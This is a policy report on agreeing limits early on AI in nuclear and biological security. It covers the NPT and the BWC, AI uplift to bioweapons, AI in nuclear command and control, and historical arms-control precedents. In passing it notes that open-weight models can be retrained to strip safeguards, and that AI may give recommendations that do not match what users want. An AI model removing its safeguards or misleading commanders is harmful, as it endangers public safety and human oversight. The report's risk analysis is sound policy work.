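# Anticipatory arms control: agreeing limits on AI in nuclear and biological security in advance

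## How AI bears on nuclear and biological weapons

Artificial intelligence (AI) bears on nuclear and biological weapons in three ways. People can use it to help them make such weapons. States can build it into the systems their armed forces use to interpret warnings and make decisions. Inspectors can use it to check whether a government is keeping its promises. The main treaties on these weapons date from the 1960s and 1970s, long before such software existed.

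*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), by Shaw, Herzog and Potter of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, argues for anticipatory arms control, in which parties agree to restraint before a technology is put to military use or becomes too widespread to restrict. Judging that proposal requires knowing what the existing agreements do and what kind of AI is in question.

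### Arms control and the two treaties

Arms control is the practice by which states, usually rivals, agree to limit the number or kinds of weapons they have, or to ban them altogether. States accept these limits because they gain something in return. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, agreements that work well provide predictability and help avoid dangerous and costly build-ups. Most agreements rely on verification, which means collecting and assessing evidence of whether the parties are complying. The related aim of nonproliferation is to keep weapons from states and groups that do not yet have them, whereas a treaty between Washington and Moscow caps existing arsenals.

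The central nonproliferation agreement is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. According to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, 191 states have joined, more than have ratified any other arms limitation agreement. The treaty is a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states commit to the goal of disarmament, and all members get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, to weapons. The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty, and their 2026 meeting ended without an agreed document. In November 2026 Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the treaty,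 as Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported.

The main agreement for biology is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has been in force since 1975 and has 189 parties. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The BWC was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. As UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* sets out, the parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. They also undertake to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so, which is the provision that applies to private companies, though only through national law. The convention's 15 articles include no verification system. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, but there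 is no biological counterpart of the IAEA to send inspectors.

Two of those 15 articles are in tension. One forbids the parties to help anybody acquire biological weapons, while another promises them the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Very often the same equipment and information can serve both peaceful ends and military or otherwise harmful ones, which is known as the problem of dual use. The parties have not resolved it in fifty years of meetings. When their working group met in August 2026, controls on transfers were still among the most contested questions, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The group is also supposed to make recommendations on compliance and verification before the convention's next review conference in 2027, and it had five negotiating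 days left after the August session.

### The AI models in question

The two kinds of AI model that matter here are frontier models and biological design tools. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, such as those behind the best-known chatbots. It can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks by itself. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, genes or organisms. People with no scientific training can question a frontier model in plain language, whereas design tools are mostly useful to people who already know what to ask for and what to do with the result.

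Both are dual use, and both are made by broadly the same process. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), a primer for European Union officials, describes it in five steps: developers gather a large body of data, curate it, run learning algorithms over it to produce the model, test the model, and correct its behaviour through human feedback. What the model has learned is stored in the strengths of a vast number of connections between artificial neurons, and nobody can point to the place where it stores a particular piece of knowledge.

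Arms control has mostly dealt with things an inspector can count, such as missile silos, but Shaw and colleagues observe that the most important effects of AI may appear in the systems it changes. They add that the danger depends less on the model than on who is using it, what information it can reach and which decisions it may shape. The same model could help a vaccine researcher and then, unchanged, help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

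### Making weapons, making decisions, checking on others

Most public attention goes to the possibility that AI could help someone make a weapon, usually a terrorist group that lacks the expertise to do it alone. Shaw and colleagues call this the "bomb in a cave" and think it is a legitimate fear, especially in biology, but a poor guide to the whole field. They also worry that a technically advanced country could use AI to get past a bottleneck in building its first nuclear weapon, or that an existing nuclear power could use purpose-built AI to design more sophisticated warheads.

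At least one biological case has already been reported. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said it had blocked scientists who used them "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the company announced this together with other misuse it had blocked, including cyberattacks and surveillance. This is a company's account of its own customers, and "could support" falls well short of a finding that anybody was building a weapon. Still, these users were scientists, which fits the cave picture badly.

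States can also use AI in their own military decisions. Armed forces already use it to sift surveillance data, recommend targets and plan operations. One American programme cited by Reinhold and colleagues aims to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. That programme is for conventional warfare, where a mistake can be terrible without destroying a country. The nuclear equivalent would be to use AI in nuclear command and control, the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state orders, launches or holds back its nuclear weapons. In her chapter of the compendium, Alice Saltini finds that this could improve intelligence and give a clearer picture of events, but that it also carries risks of unreliable output, cyberattack and recommendations that do not match what users want.

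Software that ranks the warnings reaching a president, or estimates how an adversary will respond, shapes the decision to launch nuclear weapons even if a human makes it. Shaw and colleagues particularly fear that AI could convince leaders they have found a brief advantage, or a moment when escalation would benefit them. Because several governments keep large arsenals ready for prompt use, one government's misjudgement endangers everyone.

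It is hard to tell from outside how far AI has been built into nuclear weapons systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI & Tech* provides an indirect measure. It reports that 41 of the 46 weapons and related systems examined in the US nuclear modernisation plan will receive new or upgraded digital components. The figure is relevant because AI runs on digital systems, but digital components do not necessarily contain AI, and the organisation cites the figure as a point about cybersecurity.

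Finally, the same technology could help inspectors a good deal. Software that compares satellite images can flag changes at a sensitive site for a human analyst to review. Other software can combine signs that mean little alone, such as purchasing patterns, orders for biological materials and activity in remotely operated laboratories. Shaw and colleagues also suggest building detailed computer replicas of sensitive facilities so that inspectors arrive with better questions. Most of these uses are still only possibilities. Even so, a blanket ban on AI in nuclear and biological matters would rule out useful tools, so any sensible limit has to name particular uses.

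### Why biology is the harder case for control

Nuclear weapons need things that are scarce and difficult to hide. A builder must obtain fissile material, manufacture parts to high precision, and find a way to test and deliver the weapon. These steps require large facilities, specialised supplies and usually the resources of a state, so advice alone, however good, is not enough. The IAEA can do its job largely because it has material to account for and buildings to inspect.

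Biological weapons programmes give inspectors much less to check than nuclear ones. The work depends more on knowledge and practical skill, and on equipment that hospitals, universities and drug companies use every day. AI models are good at supplying the knowledge. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, AI outperformed 94 per cent of PhD-level virologists in a benchmarking exercise in April 2025. Models have improved a great deal since. But a good score does not show that a model could get an untrained person through months of laboratory work in which experiments fail for reasons nobody wrote down.

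Shaw and colleagues say that engineering a pandemic would not be easy. They are concerned about a shift from specialised knowledge towards an "assisted workflow", especially where AI is combined with cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. Those responsible for monitoring might then not know where to look until risky work was well under way.

AI therefore raises different concerns in the two domains. Scarce materials still do much to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and the more pressing question may be how AI affects decisions in states that already have them. With biological weapons, the concern is mostly that AI could help people make them, and more people might conceivably try. The difference is one of degree, because AI might also help a capable state past some of its nuclear bottlenecks, or help a terrorist group find weak points in a civilian nuclear plant,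 which the group could attack without a nuclear weapon. But a limit that suits one domain will probably not suit the other without changes.

### The setting in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it in 2010. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes the treaty as limiting the strategic weapons each country could possess and deploy, including a cap of 1,550 deployed warheads for each country.

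For the first time in more than half a century, no binding limits apply to the strategic arsenals of the two countries that hold the overwhelming majority of the world's nuclear weapons (Guterres, 2026, *Statement by the Secretary-General*).

The treaty's caps may still hold in practice, although it has expired. In September 2025, Russia offered to keep observing the central limits for a year. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This statement of intent has no legal force, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the September offer did not include verification.

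The United States wants a new treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing stockpile, but China has declined to join. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026), so it has less reason to accept a ceiling. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Trump also said that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing.

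Unlike nuclear warheads, the most capable AI models come from private companies. These companies tend to learn a new model's capabilities long before any government or international body can respond, as Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. They therefore end up making security decisions whether or not they want to.

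Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations because the model's skill in cybersecurity and biology could do good or harm (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*). When the company launched Claude Fable 5 for general customers in June 2026, safeguards automatically passed certain biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they were catching too much harmless work, but it continued to bar areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The initial safeguards and the decision to loosen them may both have been right, but no shared rule set out which requests Anthropic should block or obliged competitors to block the same ones.

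Governments can restrict access to AI models. Days after the June launch, Anthropic took Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 offline to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Later that month OpenAI limited its own new model to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). But the administration was mainly worried about hacking, and an executive order that month set up only a voluntary framework for vetting models before release. These case-by-case interventions by one government fall far short of an agreement between states.

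Speed matters because people will resist giving up a piece of software once officers plan around it or laboratories and companies build their work on it. But a limit set too early can restrict the wrong things, as happened on a small scale when Fable 5 refused harmless biology requests. Can governments and companies agree limits on these uses of AI before they become ordinary, and should they?

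## What anticipatory arms control means, and earlier attempts at it

Shaw and colleagues define anticipatory arms control as an effort to secure restraint on a technology before it takes forms that are "already militarized or difficult to restrict". The idea dates back to at least 2019, when Canfil studied anticipatory agreements between states in *Controlling Tomorrow*. These are agreements about technology that neither side has yet. Shaw and colleagues use the term more broadly, and their definition leaves much unspecified.

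### Taking the definition apart

Shaw and colleagues want to restrain decisions more than objects. The three decisions they name are releasing a model's capabilities, adopting them in nuclear planning, and building them into biological infrastructure, which presumably means the laboratories, suppliers and remote services that biologists depend on. They argue that there is much less room for restraint once people have taken these steps.

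Shaw and colleagues also want AI companies to take part, alongside governments and security experts. This stretches the term "arms control". Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, count only agreements between states, which can cover anything from research on a weapon to its use in war. A company has no armed forces to hold back and cannot sign a treaty, and unless a law or contract binds it, its restraint lasts only as long as its managers want it to. Companies are included for the practical reason that they decide when to release a model.

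The trickiest word in the definition is "or", because a technology can be militarised and still be possible to restrict. The United States used nuclear weapons in 1945, 25 years before the NPT came into force, and the treaty has still done much to limit their spread because fissile material is scarce. Software can become impossible to restrict before any military uses it, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

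To explain what makes a technology "difficult to restrict", Shaw and colleagues draw on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that restraint becomes harder when outsiders cannot easily distinguish military from civilian uses, and when a technology is deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the economy. Both conditions apply to AI. Armed forces already use it, so under this definition it is too late for anticipatory control of AI as a whole. The definition only makes sense for particular uses, such as advising on a nuclear launch or guiding a novice through dangerous laboratory work.

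### When a use has become normal

Shaw and colleagues also want action before new patterns become "normalized", but do not explain how to tell when that has happened. This report uses its own test, which counts a use as normalised when institutions rely on it, rivals expect it, and refusing it brings serious disadvantages.

Bombing from the air had reached that point by the early 1930s. Britain's Royal Air Force had built its plans around long-range bombers, and strategists on all sides assumed that enemy bombers would get through any defences. When the United States proposed a universal ban on bombers at the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932–34, other governments rejected it, partly because they feared that a country that scrapped its bombers would be vulnerable to a neighbour that converted its airliners. None of these obstacles existed at the turn of the century, before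 the aeroplane was invented.

A technology can be normal in one setting and not in another. Police forces and private gun owners routinely use expanding bullets, which flatten on impact, while most armies have kept to an 1899 ban on them. So even though AI is normal in offices and universities, it may not be normal in nuclear command and control.

The test is hard to apply in time to secret military programmes, because outsiders may not learn for years that an institution relies on something. By the time all three signs are plain, it is too late, so negotiators would have to act on early and partial evidence.

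### Preventive arms control and other neighbours

The closest relative is preventive arms control, which natural scientists in Germany took up after the missile protests of the 1980s. Altmann (2026), in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, sets out the method in four steps. Scientists first work out what a technology could physically do. They then ask how armed forces would probably use it, against which targets, and in what unusual ways. Next they go through a list of possible harms:

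- Would it undermine existing treaties or break the laws of war?
- Could it serve weapons of mass destruction?
- Could it destabilise a military balance or speed up an arms race?
- Is it likely to spread?
- Would it endanger people, the environment or society?

If the answer on even one criterion is bad, the scientists take the last step, which is to draft possible limits, work out how to verify them and decide how much civilian activity they must cover. Ideally, states then negotiate a binding treaty. *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann, 2005) applied the criteria to nanotechnology and considered limits on distributed sensors, new conventional weapons and devices implanted in the body.

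The two ideas differ mostly in when limits must be agreed. In Altmann's version, states agree limits on systems before armed forces introduce them. Shaw and colleagues think the chance may be lost earlier, when a company releases a model, so they want companies involved. Altmann also provides a procedure for deciding which uses deserve a limit, which Shaw and colleagues do not.

Altmann acknowledges that many treaties contain preventive elements, from the nuclear test bans to the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles, but that they did not significantly slow the general race to build better weapons during or after the Cold War. Efforts to limit missile defence succeeded only in part. In 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe argued publicly that defences could not protect a country from nuclear missiles and would lead both superpowers to build more missiles. Such arguments contributed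 to the 1972 treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited missile defences. But the two governments did not ban missiles that carry several warheads, although the physicist Herbert York had warned that these were linked to the defences. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

Information technology looks even harder to control. Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler, in *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle*, used the missile defence case to ask whether states could build similar arms control for cyberwar and robotics. They concluded that a ban on specific information technologies is hardly achievable, because states would struggle to define a "cyberweapon" and to verify that nobody was using one.

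Nonproliferation works by denying newcomers access to the underlying technology, and it has worked rather well with nuclear weapons. When the NPT came into force, many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades, but today there are nine. For AI, however, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), the longer version of Lamberth and Scharre's study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, rates an attempt to "bottle up" the technology as unlikely to succeed, because it is widely available and has so many civilian uses. Anticipatory arms control would also restrict the countries that lead in the technology, such as the United States if it agreed to keep software out of a launch decision. Nonproliferation and anticipatory arms control overlap, and Altmann counts the NPT among the treaties with preventive elements because most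 of its members promised to forgo weapons they had never had.

A company's own safety policy can look identical to arms control from outside, since a treaty might also require the company to withhold a capability or refuse certain requests. But the company can change its policy alone, as Anthropic did when it loosened its biology blocks after two months, and its competitors owe it nothing. Arms control needs each side to hold back because the other does, though it does not always need a signed text. The United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons in the 1980s without any formal agreement. Shaw and colleagues welcome the more restrictive release practices that some companies have tried. Agreed rules may well come from those practices, but they remain company policy until someone else relies on them.

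A general halt to AI development would be a much larger undertaking. CNAS compares a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states agreeing on "no industrialization". Those states did limit some products of industry, such as exploding bullets, but they could not have given up industry itself. Shaw and colleagues do not ask for a halt, and they want inspectors to use AI. Péczeli (2024) is more sceptical about arms control, and holds that states can adapt it to manage competition in emerging technologies, including AI, but not to limit their development. If that is right, rules on how states use AI are more likely to succeed than rules on what companies may build, but much of the biological problem concerns what companies build.

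### Five limits that states agreed early

Lamberth and Scharre list cases in which states successfully regulated something in advance: blinding lasers, biological weapons, the use of the environment as a weapon, nuclear weapons on the seabed and in space, and military bases in Antarctica and on the moon. The list is impressive, but less so when judged by what each government gave up.

One early attempt at anticipatory arms control failed. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons. Military balloons were not new, and France had disbanded a balloon corps a century earlier, but nobody had a balloon that could hit a target with any accuracy. Delegates worried that weapons would float over the front line and fall on undefended cities, but they also expected a steerable, more accurate craft soon. They therefore limited the ban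 to five years, in effect giving up the weapon only until it worked.

By the time of the second Hague conference in 1907, several countries had made progress in aviation. France, Germany and Italy opposed renewing the ban because each had something to lose. Britain, which had refused to ratify the first version, now supported an extension because it feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy. The renewal was never generally ratified. Delegates also forbade the bombardment of "undefended" towns by any means, but this wording left defended towns open to attack. Aircraft first dropped bombs in war in 1911. In the First World War Germany launched 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain alone, and in 1939 it justified its bombing of Warsaw on the ground that the city had defences.

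The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has done far better. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear warheads and rockets that could reach orbit, but neither had stationed a warhead there. The treaty bars parties from placing weapons of mass destruction in space and from putting weapons of any kind on the moon. During the negotiations the Soviet Union tried to link limits on weapons in space to wider disarmament of short- and medium-range missiles, but later dropped this demand. The ban on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space has held. The two countries gave up little by accepting it, because it did not cover long-range missiles, whose warheads only pass through space on the way to their targets.

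The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans parties from placing nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. When it was agreed, such seabed weapons existed mostly as an idea. The Soviet Union wanted to demilitarise the seabed completely and open every installation on it to inspection. The United States refused because it relied on underwater sensors to track submarines and did not want Soviet inspectors near its other equipment. American negotiators argued that a nuclear installation on the seabed would be too large and elaborate to hide, and the parties settled for monitoring each other by their own means. This treaty has held too. Both countries already had submarines that could carry nuclear missiles and move about, so a launcher fixed to the ocean floor offered little advantage.

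The BWC is an odd member of this group, because biological weapons already existed when governments opened the convention for signature in 1972. The United States had built an arsenal of them and had renounced it only three years earlier, after concluding, among other things, that they were of limited use on the battlefield. The convention was still anticipatory, because its ban on development covers engineered organisms and its parties accepted it before genetic engineering had become a practical tool. Scientists did not meet at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of that work until 1975.

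The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start, building a second generation of biological weapons in a huge secret programme that continued into the 1990s. Lamberth and Scharre count the convention as a success with exceptions. Most states do seem to have obeyed it, but that description is generous when one of the leading parties ignored the treaty for about two decades. The programme also shows that governments can disagree about how useful a weapon is. American officials thought they were giving up a poor weapon, while Soviet officials evidently thought it was worth the risk of being caught, which was small because there were no inspectors.

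The ban on blinding lasers is the earlier attempt closest to what Shaw and colleagues have in mind. By the 1990s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and engineers knew that a laser could also destroy a soldier's sight. Sweden and Switzerland had called for a ban in 1986, with support from the International Committee of the Red Cross, but most governments had regarded the subject as science fiction. The Red Cross tried to make the danger vivid by comparing lasers with the poison gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Early in 1995, two types of laser weapon that could blind people came on the market. The American defence department cancelled its own research programme and changed its position. Later that year governments adopted a protocol that forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently.

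The protocol limits the purpose for which a laser is designed, not its power or any other technical feature. So far, countries have complied with it. It permits "dazzlers", which blind a person temporarily, so an army can still use a laser to put an enemy soldier briefly out of action.

### What makes limits succeed or fail

Lamberth and Scharre studied attempts at arms control from antiquity to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They group the factors that affect success under desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a government weighs a weapon's military value against its horror, which includes cruelty to soldiers, indiscriminate killing of civilians and the danger of upsetting a military balance. Feasibility depends on whether the parties can state clearly what they are giving up, keep their own forces within the limits, tell whether others are complying, and get agreement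 from all the countries that matter.

Military value matters most in whether states agree to limit a weapon. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible than chemical ones, but states have largely given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons give them a military advantage that nothing else does. CNAS builds on the work of two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both concluded that effectiveness is arguably the most important factor. Watts also found that weapons are harder to control once armed forces have widely deployed them. He was not writing about AI, but his finding is consistent with the worry about normalisation.

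Simple bans work better than complicated permissions. Enemies can recognise a line such as "no gas" without talking to each other. Rules that allowed submarines and bombers for some purposes but not others broke down in wartime, partly because armed forces could not keep to them. A submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship, as the law required, could be rammed or shot at. In August 1940 German crews who had lost their way bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both governments soon abandoned the restraint they had tried to keep. Elaborate rules can work, as American and Soviet missile treaties did for years, but those treaties had only two parties and applied in peacetime.

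This is discouraging for AI, because "no AI" is a much less clear limit than "no gas". People disagree about which software counts as AI. A ban on a specific use of AI might be clear enough, and Lamberth and Scharre think some such bans are possible.

Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to have little effect on whether states comply. States broke formal treaties in both world wars and have kept to informal understandings for decades. Fear that the other side will respond in kind matters more. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Earlier agreements also help later ones. The campaign against landmines probably made the ban on cluster munitions possible, and modern treaties on chemical and biological weapons draw on an ancient dislike of poison.

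The survey gives reasons for and against negotiating limits early. Governments give up a weapon more easily when their forces do not yet depend on it and no faction in their military is defending it. But nobody knows how useful a new weapon will be, so cautious governments prefer not to rule it out. Negotiators also tend to guess wrong about how a technology will develop. In 1899 they banned gas delivered by projectiles, but in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters. CNAS concludes that early limits work better when they are based on a weapon's purpose, as the laser protocol is, than when they are based on technical details that may change.

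### Early, or merely useless?

The early bans covering space, the seabed and lasers are weak evidence that banning weapons early works, because governments sign bans when they expect to give up little. If they readily give up weapons they do not want, and refuse or abandon limits on those they do, the successful early bans will mostly cover weapons of little use, whether or not timing made any difference. Anyone who studies only the successes will then credit timing. CNAS comes close to conceding this for the most striking cases, bans on taking weapons to new places such as the moon and Antarctica, which succeeded only where the line was clear and the military value low.

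Governments tried to ban poison gas both early and late, which allows a rough comparison. The 1899 ban on gas projectiles came before anyone had developed them. It failed within months of the outbreak of the First World War, when generals were desperate to break a stalemate and did not know what gas could do. The 1925 ban on using chemical weapons was not anticipatory, since gas had already been used in that war. By the Second World War every major power held chemical weapons, yet those powers largely kept them off the battlefield. Japan used gas against China, which had none to use in return. The later ban probably held because generals had learned that gas would bring retaliation without winning the war. This knowledge explains the different outcomes better than the timing of the bans does.

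Expanding bullets are useful, though. Police forces prefer them because they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit someone else. Britain insisted on their value in colonial wars, but by 1907 it had accepted the ban out of concern for its reputation. Armies have mostly kept to it since, which has meant giving up a small advantage over ordinary bullets, which do nearly the same job. Chemical weapons also have some value, if only because they force enemy troops to fight in masks and heavy suits.

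A weapon becomes more useful as armed forces train people, write plans and buy equipment around it. The bomber of 1935 was more useful to Britain than the balloon of 1899 partly because the machines had improved, and partly because Britain had spent years organising an air force to use them. A ban that stops this investment may be one reason a weapon never becomes useful. Blinding lasers might have become more useful in this way if the American research programme had continued for another ten years. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but the historical record cannot really test it, because nobody can observe how useful a banned weapon would have become without the ban.

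Early rules that fail can also be useful to later negotiators. When Britain began making expanding bullets in the 1890s, other governments could argue that they violated the spirit of the 1868 ban on exploding bullets. The early rules on bombing gave the League of Nations a basis for condemning air raids on civilians in the 1930s. But formal rules that properly governed air attacks came only in 1977, after two world wars. If limits on AI in nuclear or biological matters took as long to mature, they would be of little help to anyone alive now.

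AI as a whole is more like the aeroplane than the seabed launcher, because governments and armed forces expect a great deal of it. CNAS warns that this expectation alone, even where it is exaggerated, could make them refuse limits. But individual uses differ. Hardly any government gains from a public chatbot that can help a stranger make a pathogen, so states would lose little from a limit there, though companies might lose some legitimate business. Letting software launch nuclear weapons without a human decision also looks unattractive to leaders who want to keep control, except perhaps in a state that fears losing its leadership in a first strike. Commanders will, however, have good reasons to want software that sifts warning data faster than people can, so a limit on it would face the same difficulty as the balloon ban did in 1907.

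One way out of the selection problem is to find cases where a state accepted an early limit on something it thought valuable. Canfil suggests that a state leading in a technology will want to bargain early only if it is unusually far-sighted and has reason to think its advantage will be brief. Leading states keep their technology secret so that rivals cannot copy it, but their rivals are secretive too, so the leader cannot tell how close they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or in service somewhere, and it is too late for an anticipatory agreement. Canfil supports this with a formal model, data on anticipatory agreements since 1850, and two little-known cases: weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems.

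Britain in 1907 fits the pattern loosely. It wanted to restrain bombing because it saw its naval advantage shrinking. The countries ahead in the air saw no reason to stop. On this account, an American or Chinese government is likely to accept limits on a valuable use of AI only if it believes its rival will soon have the same capability, and secrecy on both sides makes that belief hard to form.

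## The argument for agreeing limits early

States that lead in a technology seldom bargain early over something they value, but that does not settle whether they ought to. Shaw and colleagues think they should, though they make their case in the course of describing a conference and never set it out step by step. Put in order, it needs six premises:

1. AI can change the danger from nuclear and biological weapons.
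2. Restraint gets harder once somebody has released a capability or adopted it.
3. The existing forums will not act in time.
4. Negotiators can already specify useful limits.
5. The parties can check one another's compliance well enough.
6. The governments and companies that matter could accept the limits.

The urgency comes mostly from the second and third premises. If restraint will be as easy in five years as it is today, or if the existing forums will agree limits anyway, governments can wait until they know more. This section tests the second premise, and later sections test the other five.

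### How restraint gets harder

Publishing a model's weights is the hardest step to undo. The weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model privately. A company that keeps its weights private can repair a dangerous model for every customer at once, or withdraw it, but it can do neither after publishing them. Hosting sites can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* determined people can still find copies elsewhere and retrain them to remove the safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision.

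Most of the useful precautions therefore have to come before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times more effective at resisting malicious retraining than adding defences afterwards, although the model may lose some beneficial skills too. For now, at least, running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the danger.

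If one company holds back, its rivals may also not do the same. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on troubleshooting and the practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and two Chinese open models did about as well. On prominent benchmarks the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If that gap persists, anyone will be able to download today's most advanced capabilities within about a year. Each company can then argue, often correctly, that its release adds very little to the risk, even though many such releases together can add a lot.

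Organisations can come to depend on a tool quickly. Anthropic won a $200 million American defence contract in July 2025, and its Claude models soon became the first to run on the military's classified networks, according to the trade publication Capacity (2026). In early 2026 the company and the Pentagon fell out because Anthropic wanted to rule out some uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) said Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". In March, according to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump gave the armed forces, which were then using Claude in the war on Iran, six months to phase it out.

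Technicians could swap out Claude in minutes, but Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that retraining the people who relied on it would take much longer. Users told Capacity that replacing it throughout their work could take up to 18 months. Air Force Times found that some users were stalling and others were preparing to go back to Claude when the dispute ended.

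This dependence had formed in about eight months. It is also a mild case, since the Pentagon wanted a different supplier and planned to keep using AI. None of these reports concerned nuclear command and control, where changes presumably come more slowly. But if an organisation finds it this hard to give up one company's model after deciding to do so, a treaty that required it to give up a whole use of AI would meet much more resistance.

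Economic interests also make limits harder to agree later. Parson observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to come later and fall on everyone. By the time regulators understand the harm, the product has companies and customers who will defend it. A company whose chatbot refuses to answer biology questions loses business immediately, and the people it may have protected never find out.

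### Practices that governments restricted late

Late restraint is still possible. Parson reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that control usually lags behind technology but often catches up. Manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before governments required cleaner exhaust. Industry was already using chlorofluorocarbons on a large scale when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer, and governments gradually brought those under control too. Parson even thinks regulators gain an advantage over time, because as an industry grows, its harm becomes harder to deny and engineers find cheaper ways to avoid it.

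Armed forces have also given up things they were using. The United States used tear gas in the Vietnam War, and it was generally agreed that giving it up would endanger American troops. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 does not mention tear gas, but other governments read its broad ban on gas as covering the newer, stronger kinds. The United States eventually agreed not to use tear gas against enemy combatants (Canfil, *Convergent Flexibility*, 2026).

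AI may differ from these cases in two ways. First, pollution builds up gradually, so governments could act late. Parson concedes that catching up counts as success only if the delay doesn't cause sudden or irreversible damage, and a pandemic or a nuclear war would cause such damage. Second, governments could still restrict what was already in use, because old cars wear out and armies obey orders. A president could likewise order software out of nuclear command and control, though perhaps not if a rival relied on similar software and neither wanted to go first. But a president could not recall a published model, so the second premise is strong for the open release of models with dangerous biological skills and much weaker for nuclear decisions.

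### Too early to know, too late to change

Acting at once has its own problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act before the evidence is strong may write useless rules, and those who wait may allow serious harm.

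Parson finds the dilemma mild when a new technology does harm in a familiar way. He finds it severe when the harm depends on how people and governments respond, or when one name covers many loosely related capabilities, and he puts AI in this last group. Particular uses of AI may be easier, and biology offers a better case for acting early than nuclear security does. A pathogen designed with AI would still make people ill in ways that doctors largely understand, so negotiators know roughly what they want to prevent. Nobody knows, however, how nuclear commanders will behave after ten years of working with software that ranks warnings for them.

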